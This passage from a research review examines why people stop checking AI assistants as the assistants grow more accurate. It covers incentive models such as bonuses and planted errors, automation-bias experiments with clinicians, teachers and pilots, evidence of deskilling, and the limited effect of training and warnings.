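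The objection narrows the result but does not refute it. In the model, people reduce their effort because they believe the AI is good, so a test has to give them that belief. Eight practice cases could hardly have done so, since the weaker AI would have made about two errors on average and the better one about one. The design can therefore support the claim that people spend less time when they receive a better AI and are told it is better. Whether they would also spend less time if an assistant improved without their being told remains untested, as does whether a more cautious description of the better AI would have kept up their effort.

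Collins also points out that the 85% accurate AI would, on its own, have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points. The recruiters' main mistake was therefore overruling it too often, and an employer who wanted accurate decisions on this task would have done best to leave them to the AI. Compared with less experienced recruiters, more experienced ones gained more from the 75% accurate AI but less from the perfect predictions, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgement.

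### Paying people to check

An employer might try to restore the motive to check by paying a bonus for every correct final output. If a check costs the worker 2 and catches 80% of errors, it raises the chance of the bonus by 0.8p, where p is the assistant's error rate. For checking to be worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 2/(0.8p), which is 50 at an error rate of 5%, 250 at 1% and 2,500 at 0.1%. The employer has to pay it on almost every output, because almost every output is correct even without a check.

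Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. If a missed error costs the employer 10,000, a check at an error rate of 1% saves 80 on average and costs the worker 2. The check is worth doing, but not worth a bonus of 250 per output. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational organisation may then delay adopting the AI, rely on it without oversight, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon's own advice includes using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

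Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general result. In their model, a worker receives the AI's output and chooses an amount of effort e, which determines the catch rate h(e). The share of correct final outputs is

1 − p[1 − h(e)].

The employer cannot see the worker's effort and pays according to which outputs are correct. This covers schemes that use bonuses per output, random spot checks, rewards for overall accuracy or comparisons with other workers.

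A little more effort raises accuracy by only p × h′(e), where h′(e) is the rate at which effort increases the catch rate. For the effort to be worthwhile, pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of at least

(marginal cost of effort) / [p × h′(e)].

Under a linear rule this rate is the same at every level of accuracy, so total pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. A nonlinear rule can be cheaper because pay can stay low for mediocre accuracy and rise steeply near perfection. Yin and colleagues show that pay must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p) if the worker is indifferent to risk, and faster if the worker dislikes risk. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, 1/p rises tenfold but log(1/p) rises only by half.

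This result depends largely on two assumptions. One is that pay can never be negative. If the employer could fine the worker 250 for each wrong output, a worker facing a 1% error rate would have just enough reason to check. If the worker checks, the fines would average only 0.5 per output, and a base payment of 2.5 would cover both the fines and the effort of checking.

The other assumption is that a single payment rule must keep the worker checking at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can spend less by paying a bonus for each error-free batch. At an error rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 outputs has an 82% chance of being free of errors if the worker checks everything, and a 37% chance if the worker checks nothing. A bonus of about 4,400 for a perfect batch makes checking worthwhile for the worker and costs the employer about 3.6 per output, instead of 2,500. But the employer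 must then be able to find every remaining error in the batch, which often requires a careful human.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution. The employer replaces a small random share of the AI's outputs, written ρ, with errors whose correct answers are already known, and pays a bonus b for each one that the worker puts right. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best amount of effort satisfies

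ρ × b × h′(e) = marginal cost of effort.

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this equation, so the motive to check no longer weakens as the AI improves. In the running example, if 5% of outputs contain planted errors, a bonus of 50 per catch makes a check worth its cost of 2. The employer pays an average of 2 per output whether the AI makes an error in one output in a hundred or one in a million.

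The scheme works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary output without checking. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past, or altering its outputs in plausible ways. They argue that imperfect disguise may be acceptable in work such as proofreading, where finding an error takes much more effort than fixing it. The worker still has to read everything to find the planted errors and will notice others along the way. This argument is weaker if the AI's remaining errors are subtler than the planted ones.

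The model also leaves out false alarms. Its workers either correct an error or accept the output. In a task with two possible answers, a real worker could collect all the bonuses by reversing every answer the AI gave. So an employer would also have to penalise wrong objections, which requires some outputs already known to be correct.

Yin and colleagues used real survey and protein data in their experiments but assumed how workers would respond to the bonuses. The results therefore support the mathematics but provide little evidence about whether professionals would behave this way. Planted errors may also help as practice and feedback, even when nobody is paid for finding them.

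### Less effort without more deference

Economic models of checking usually assume that people who stop making an effort accept the machine's answer. The experimental results in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) do not fit this assumption neatly. In the experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and next to each statement they saw an estimate by GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated at 80% really were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a better chance of winning $20 if their own probability estimates were accurate.

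People did check less when the answer seemed settled, spending about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. But they didn't always follow the AI, and whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer. They improved on the AI's answers only where it was unsure, reaching 62% accuracy on statements where its estimate was no better than chance. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%.

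In a second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five arrangements, including eight statements with the AI's estimates and eight without. The estimates reduced the average time per statement from about 48 to 45 seconds but raised accuracy from 69% to 72%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much the lost effort had harmed participants' own judgement, apart from what they learned from the AI. The harm was close to zero across all statements, but nearly three percentage points on those the AI rated as probably false.

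Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence was a larger problem than their distrust of the AI. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The researchers estimated that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the distrust would have added only 0.1.

This is evidence against a simple version of the effort model. A better assistant can make people look less closely and still leave them willing to overrule it on weak evidence, so they raise false alarms as well as miss errors. The experiment also weakens the case for deliberately using a worse AI, because more precise estimates improved joint accuracy even though people put in less effort.

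The participants, however, were not professionals, and they learned the right answer after every statement. Agarwal and colleagues note that an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite cause for the same behaviour, since the radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but distrusted the AI. This experiment also used the same AI throughout and varied how certain it was about each statement. The results are therefore more direct evidence of how people divide effort between easy and hard cases than of what happens when an assistant improves.

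Agarwal and colleagues used their results to project what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search but without human help, it was right on 86.4% of the statements. If people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, letting them decide every case would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. The best arrangement would have people decide only the 13.9% of statements on which the model was least certain, and would reach 86.7%. Human checking would therefore add at most 0.3 percentage points to the model's accuracy on this task.

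### What a course can change

A course can teach people how to check, but it doesn't make errors more common or increase what the checker gains by finding one. In the example at the start, a course that raised the catch rate from 80% to 100% would lower the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile only from 2.5% to 2%. A course that halved the time a check takes would do more, lowering it to 1.25%. Neither course would give someone a reason to check an assistant that makes an error in one of every thousand outputs.

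Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, apply similar reasoning to a person who can accept the AI's answer or work out their own, and who knows how likely each is to be right. If a right answer is worth 10 units more than a wrong one and the effort of working one out subtracts 1 unit, the person should accept the AI's answer even when their own would be up to ten percentage points more likely to be right. Holstein and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that the remedy is to change incentives rather than train users.

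Their experiment shows that this is not easy either. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's advice. One group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. A second earned less per answer but got a bonus for each image they classified correctly without accepting the AI's answer, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. A third got a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. Its accuracy rose by just one point, to 65.3%, and it found the work more demanding and finished fewer images. Rewarding independence can therefore lower accuracy if the rewards are poorly targeted.

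The case against training is also too strong, because people do not usually know how likely the assistant is to be wrong. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 5% will skip worthwhile checks, which is the situation in which Qi and Wang's model predicts harm from a better AI. A course can correct that belief. But a course can also reduce checking if it teaches people who overestimate the error rate that the assistant is very reliable. These people may check more than is worthwhile for them, and Dell'Acqua's model implies that their mistaken distrust improves joint accuracy. Training is most likely to help when it makes checks quicker or shows people which outputs are likely to be wrong, since checking a risky tenth of the work can be worthwhile when checking all of it is not.

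### Duty and liability

Professionals also care about things other than pay and effort. A doctor may dread missing a cancer as much as the hospital does, which raises L in the formula and lowers the doctor's threshold to the hospital's. This motive still weakens as the assistant improves, because a missed cancer becomes less likely. But a belief that one ought to check regardless makes skipping a check unpleasant in itself, so it offsets C at any error rate. Whether professional norms alone can sustain attention when AI rarely fails therefore depends on which kind of norm people hold and how strongly, though the Wharton summary states that they cannot.

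Legal liability works much like the fine that Yin and colleagues' model rules out. It can make checking worthwhile at a modest average cost, but the penalty has to grow as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.01%, the fine in the earlier example would have to be 25,000 per error, and insurance would weaken its effect. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) examines whether developers or operators should be liable for harm caused by an AI system's mistakes. It concludes that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. If an assistant becomes so accurate that even a liable operator would not check it, liability only determines who pays for the harm.

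An employer could instead require proof of each check, which gives professionals the same motive to check however often the assistant is wrong. But a record that someone opened a scan or signed a form is poor evidence that they looked carefully.

Evidence from pilots suggests that feeling accountable matters more than being told one is accountable. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, by comparing pilots who already differed in their attitudes. Conscientious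 pilots may simply both feel accountable and check more, in which case the finding could help an airline choose pilots but not train them.

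## How far professional skill protects, and how AI use wears it down

Even conscientious professionals can catch only the errors they can recognise. In several medical experiments, experienced clinicians resisted wrong advice much better than trainees did, but their advantage varied greatly. In other kinds of work, expertise gave little protection. The advantage may also shrink over time, because people who leave a task to a machine get less practice at it.

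### Trainees and experienced clinicians

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. A supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions on 12 of 50 mammograms. When the suggestion was right, all three groups chose the correct BI-RADS category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 24.8% and very experienced radiologists 45.5%.

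Correct AI advice therefore hid a large difference in skill. A hospital whose AI was nearly always right would notice little difference in performance between its junior and senior radiologists until the AI made a mistake.

The experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have misjudged without AI. Readers who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category also counted as incorrect, so the very experienced group may have noticed more than 45.5% of the errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which the share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so they had less chance to use their skill.

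Training made an even larger difference among the 20 residents who read written breast-imaging cases for Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. Ten were early in their training, and ten were advanced residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, made a similar comparison among 21 clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training. Each clinician read four real case files and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. In two of the cases, an AI underlined relevant behaviour in the notes and suggested a diagnosis.

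The table shows how often people in the three experiments were correct.

| Experiment | Less experienced, right advice | Less experienced, wrong advice | More experienced, right advice | More experienced, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: BI-RADS category | 79.7% | 19.8% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: what to do next | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
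| Leroy and colleagues: autism referral | 69% | 0% | 56% | 67% |

The autism figures for wrong advice are much less certain than they look, because they come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trained clinicians got four of their six right, and the trainees got none right. If training made no difference, a result this favourable to the trained clinicians would still occur about 7% of the time.

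One of the autism cases also shows how easily people can overlook decisive evidence. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, but the AI suggested otherwise. Four of the six clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion got the case wrong, as did three of the six who worked without it.

The advanced breast-imaging residents did far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, probably because the tasks differed. The residents read a written description of each lesion, so they did not have to find or interpret anything in an image. The wrong risk estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, which made them easy to spot for anyone who knew what the described findings meant.

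The residents' ratings of the AI support this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, advanced residents' median confidence was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they could clearly tell them apart. Early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3, so they had only a vague suspicion of the wrong estimates. When the AI wrongly estimated a low risk for a malignant lesion, early-stage residents chose the right plan 48% of the time, compared with 92% when its estimate was correct.

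*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar effect of experience among readers looking for brain aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of certain harmless scans as unremarkable when they read them alone, but only 23% when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. The study had only nine readers, but the drop was smaller with more experience, as expected.

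### When expertise does not help

Practising clinicians can still follow advice that they know enough to reject. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

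Some of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on. With these, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than without explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians presumably knew that bone density does not reveal why a patient is struggling to breathe, which was enough to reject the advice, but they did not apply that knowledge to the explanations.

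*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested teachers with marks that were even easier to check. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise marked 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could find the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for teachers whose student had four answers right, and 2 for those whose student had one right.

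When the mark of 5 they were shown was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference. Most of the teachers' error therefore had nothing to do with AI, since their marks were almost as far off when they thought a colleague had given the 5.

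The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. Megalokonomou concluded in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the people expected to be the most capable users of AI were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade. But the analysis only compares how each group treated an AI's mark with how it treated a colleague's. It shows that confident teachers deferred more to the AI than to a person. It does not show that they left more errors uncorrected overall than other teachers did. Goulas and colleagues also warn that some differences between groups are uncertain. Still, there is no sign that being comfortable with technology protected teachers, and years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

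Being good at a task may not make someone good at using AI for it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments for nine teams of experienced players. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick would have scored 77.6%, so the teams must have correctly answered some questions that both AIs got wrong.

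The teams that knew the most tended to reject correct AI answers, those that knew the least tended to accept wrong ones, and those in between had the best balance. Nine teams are too few to rule out a modest relationship between how much a team knew and how well it used the AIs. But some professionals make the same mistake as the strongest teams. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters gained less from perfect predictions than their colleagues did. The trained clinicians in the autism study were right less often with correct advice (56%) than without any AI (68%), though this difference could easily be chance.

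The quiz teams got better at judging their AIs. When the two AIs disagreed, teams chose the correct answer 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% by the end. Some of the improvement may be due to changes in the questions, since each round had a different theme. But the results suggest that people can learn when to trust a particular assistant by seeing how its answers turn out, and that this knowledge is partly separate from knowing the subject.

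### Beginners who caught most mistakes

People with little experience can catch most of an assistant's errors when the evidence is easy to check. US courts issue default judgments when the person being sued does not respond, and court staff are supposed to verify that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI that judges whether a debt-collection case meets seven of these requirements and links each conclusion to passages in the court file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, some with the AI and some without.

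The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and spent about 26% less time on each requirement. They also caught most of the AI's mistakes. But when the AI was wrong, they did somewhat worse than students who had not seen its advice, so the AI led some of them into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

This experiment is unusually informative because the AI was fairly accurate. Averaged across the seven requirements, the AI was right about 92.7% of the time, and the students who used it were right about 93.7%. If the students caught more than half of the AI's errors, they must also have rejected at least about 3% of its correct conclusions, because they finished only one point ahead. Their good error-catching produced only a small net gain because they also introduced errors, as expected from the arithmetic of review when an assistant is accurate.

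Time may have mattered more than experience. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, while the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. In a sample of 92 real requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and the court had granted all six. In the experiment, students without AI rejected 73% of the cases with such defects, and students with AI rejected 82%. However, each group had only 11 defective cases, and the students may have been more inclined than the court to reject cases in general.

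### What pilots remember

Commercial pilots were among the first professionals to hand much of their work to machines. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which keeps track of the route and steers the aircraft along it.

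The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. (The flight director shows pilots what control movements to make.) They made more speed errors when they had to break off a landing, but few serious errors otherwise.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the computer normally handles. When they navigated by radio beacons without the computer and its map, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, and their errors came mostly from losing track of where they were and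 what came next.

The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots of such failures. This part directly tested whether pilots could catch a machine's errors.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Result | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
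| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed each problem. But about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. The pilots were therefore better at noticing an error than at confirming it or acting in time.

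Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they spent years flying with automation, so the experiment cannot prove that the pilots' skills declined. But all 16 said they had received considerable training in beacon navigation, and none still practised it, so forgetting is a plausible explanation. Forgetting would also fit the results of a 1971 experiment, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and recognise abnormal situations.

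The pilots' attention may also have mattered. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and took longer to deal with the false airspeed readings (r = 0.76). The researchers suggest that following the computer's work lets pilots keep skills they would otherwise gradually lose. The study had 16 pilots and no random assignment, so it is equally possible that weaker navigators were more easily distracted.

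### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens medical skill comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who had begun to use an AI that points out possible polyps during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, and the study compared those from the first three months after the AI arrived with colonoscopies from the three months before.

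Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reported the drop as 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist reported that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. The results included six cancers before and eight after, too few to show much about cancer detection.

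Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies also rose after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who do nearly twice as many examinations may be more tired or hurried, and would then find fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined. A comparison with centres that became equally busy but did not adopt AI would help separate these explanations.

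Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a perceptual skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when it was off. A reminder or a few days without AI might reverse that habit, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study measured only what doctors found, so its results fit either explanation.

The result needs replication. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and still relied on this single before-and-after study for evidence that AI use reduces unassisted detection. Sánchez concluded that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence that AI helps while doctors are using it is stronger. In two randomized trials that Sánchez reviewed, similar systems raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Both gains are larger than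 the Polish decline, so a clinic whose AI always works could find more adenomas overall even if its doctors' own skill fell.

### Skills that never form

Pilots and endoscopists learned their work before they handed part of it to a machine, but someone who has an assistant from the beginning may never learn it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested this with 52 mostly junior programmers. Each had to write two short programs with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for managing several tasks at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

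The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scores differed most on questions about debugging, in which programmers had to recognise that code was wrong and work out why. The group without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them themselves, so they probably learned more about how the library fails.

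How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who had it write or repair the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it conceptual questions, or asked it to explain the code it had written, scored 65% or more. But people chose these approaches themselves, so the better scores may partly reflect greater interest or ability. The quiz also came right after a single short task, so it shows that people learned less in that session, but not that they would remain worse after months of work with the library.

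The remedy depends partly on whether someone has lost a skill or never learned it. Someone who once navigated well can probably regain the ability faster than a beginner can learn it, and may remember enough to sense that something is wrong. A beginner who has always had an assistant has to learn the skill from scratch and may not know what is missing.

The very experienced radiologists who resisted wrong advice in 2023 presumably developed their judgement over years of reading scans largely without AI. Radiologists who train with AI from the first day may not become as resistant after the same number of years. The advanced residents' results do not show whether this is so, because nobody compared residents who had trained with AI to residents who had trained without it.

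### From unaided skill to catching errors

The colonoscopy study and the programming study measured how well people work without an assistant, not how many of an assistant's errors they catch. But in Berger and colleagues' model, if the share of the AI's errors that a person would have avoided alone falls by a fifth and nothing else changes, the catch rate also falls by a fifth. Adenoma detection in Poland fell by about a fifth, so detection of the polyps that the AI misses may have fallen by a similar amount, but nobody has measured this.

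People can vary just as much in how often they keep a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. In the autism study, trainees and trained clinicians were about equally accurate without AI, at 65% and 68%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the trainees were never right, while the trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. The samples are tiny, but the results illustrate how two groups with similar unaided accuracy could differ greatly in how many errors they catch. In the quiz tournament, too, the most knowledgeable teams were not the best at deciding when to follow AI.

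A test without AI can therefore show that someone lacks the knowledge to catch certain errors, but not that someone with the knowledge will use it after seeing a plausible wrong answer from an AI. None of these studies measured both unaided skill and the ability to catch AI errors in the same professionals over months of AI use, so how strongly the two are linked over time is unknown.

Debugging is probably closer to error-catching than most unaided tasks, because the programmer has to find a fault in code that already exists. The pilots' instrument failures are closer still. Nearly all of the pilots still noticed that something was wrong, which suggests that the willingness or ability to check and diagnose may weaken before the ability to notice a problem.

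### Practice without the assistant

Regular work without the assistant is the obvious way to preserve skills, and aviation requires something similar. US pilots may not fly under instrument rules after six months without practice, while the rules for simpler visual flying allow a much longer break. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise navigation and fault diagnosis more often, in flight or in simulators, because these skills fade sooner than control of the aircraft. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation's work more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

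Their own results offer little direct support for the practice airlines have provided. Seven of the 16 pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and those seven handled the three failures no better than the other nine. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. If so, pilots may learn to recognise those failures without learning how to investigate a new one. But such a small comparison could also miss a real benefit.

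After the doctors in the colonoscopy study began using AI, they still performed 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If AI use caused the decline in detection, doing almost half of the work unaided was not enough to prevent it. A hospital that plans one AI-free day a month should therefore not assume that this will maintain its doctors' skills. Unaided work may teach little when nobody tells doctors what they missed, and an endoscopist usually can't tell that they missed an adenoma.

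Practice without the assistant also has a drawback when the assistant improves results. In one trial, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, a clinic that did every tenth examination without AI could expect to find adenomas in about 53.4% of patients overall, and only the patients examined without AI would have the lower detection rate. Practice on old cases with known answers would avoid this and could also provide feedback, but it takes up working time.

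A compromise is to have professionals reach their own answer before they see the assistant's, as the quiz teams did. They then exercise their judgement on every case and still get the assistant's help. This saves less time, and it works only if they make a serious attempt at the first answer. It is also untested as a way to preserve skill over months or years. None of the studies described here randomly assigned professionals to different amounts of unaided work and later tested them on an assistant's mistakes, which researchers would need to do to find out whether any of these arrangements improves error-catching.

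For beginners, the timing of practice may matter more than the amount. The programming results suggest that beginners should struggle with some errors themselves before letting an assistant fix them, particularly if they will later have to supervise its work. A teaching hospital could similarly have residents complete a rotation without AI before they start using it. The advanced residents who resisted wrong estimates had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, but they also had more years of general training, so it is unclear how much the rotation protected them.

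## Courses, warnings and reminders to verify

Many employers and regulators rely on a course, a warning or an instruction to verify, because telling people that the assistant makes mistakes takes minutes, while organising regular practice without it takes months. These measures can make people follow wrong advice less often, especially when an error is obvious to anyone who looks. But people usually still miss many errors, and the measures sometimes make them reject correct advice too.

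### Physicians after a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), later published in NEJM AI, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration on Veeva describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

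Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the planted-error group.

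These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with faulty recommendations still chose the right diagnosis in about 54–62% of the affected cases, depending on whether one uses the adjusted or raw difference. Some of them may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

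The trial cannot show whether the course worked, because both groups took it. The course was valuable if untrained physicians would have lost, say, 25 points to the same errors, but it did nothing for error-catching if they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did. To find out, researchers would have to give both faulty and correct recommendations to trained and untrained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial with 60 physicians, cannot settle the question either, since all of its participants had AI training. The 2025 trial does show that after 20 hours of instruction, physicians were still vulnerable to errors they should have been able to spot.

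### Warned and unwarned people compared

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, compared instructed and uninstructed people. They randomly gave 36 final-year school students in Estonia one of two texts. The longer one explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and students spent about four minutes on it. The shorter one only introduced ChatGPT and took about one minute. The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT, and could use that solution or choose their own answer. Half the solutions were wrong.

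Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.1%, a significant difference. These averages imply that the longer text lowered the criterion from about 0.5 to 0.15, and that sensitivity (d′) was 0.4 instead of 0.7. The students who read it were therefore more willing to reject solutions but, if anything, worse at telling wrong ones from correct ones.

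Many of the students probably couldn't solve the puzzles. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time. A warning to be careful does not give such students a way to check whether an answer is right.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on a much easier task. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. For the first 60 images, a simulated AI suggested an answer. It was wrong on ten of them, always on images with the same mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI to test whether they had picked up its mistake.

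In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified images of the type the AI got wrong.

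| Experiment and information given | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warnings clearly helped in the second experiment. In the first, people told that 20% of the advice was wrong did significantly better than people told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's errors rather than its accuracy, but the evidence for that wording is weak because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

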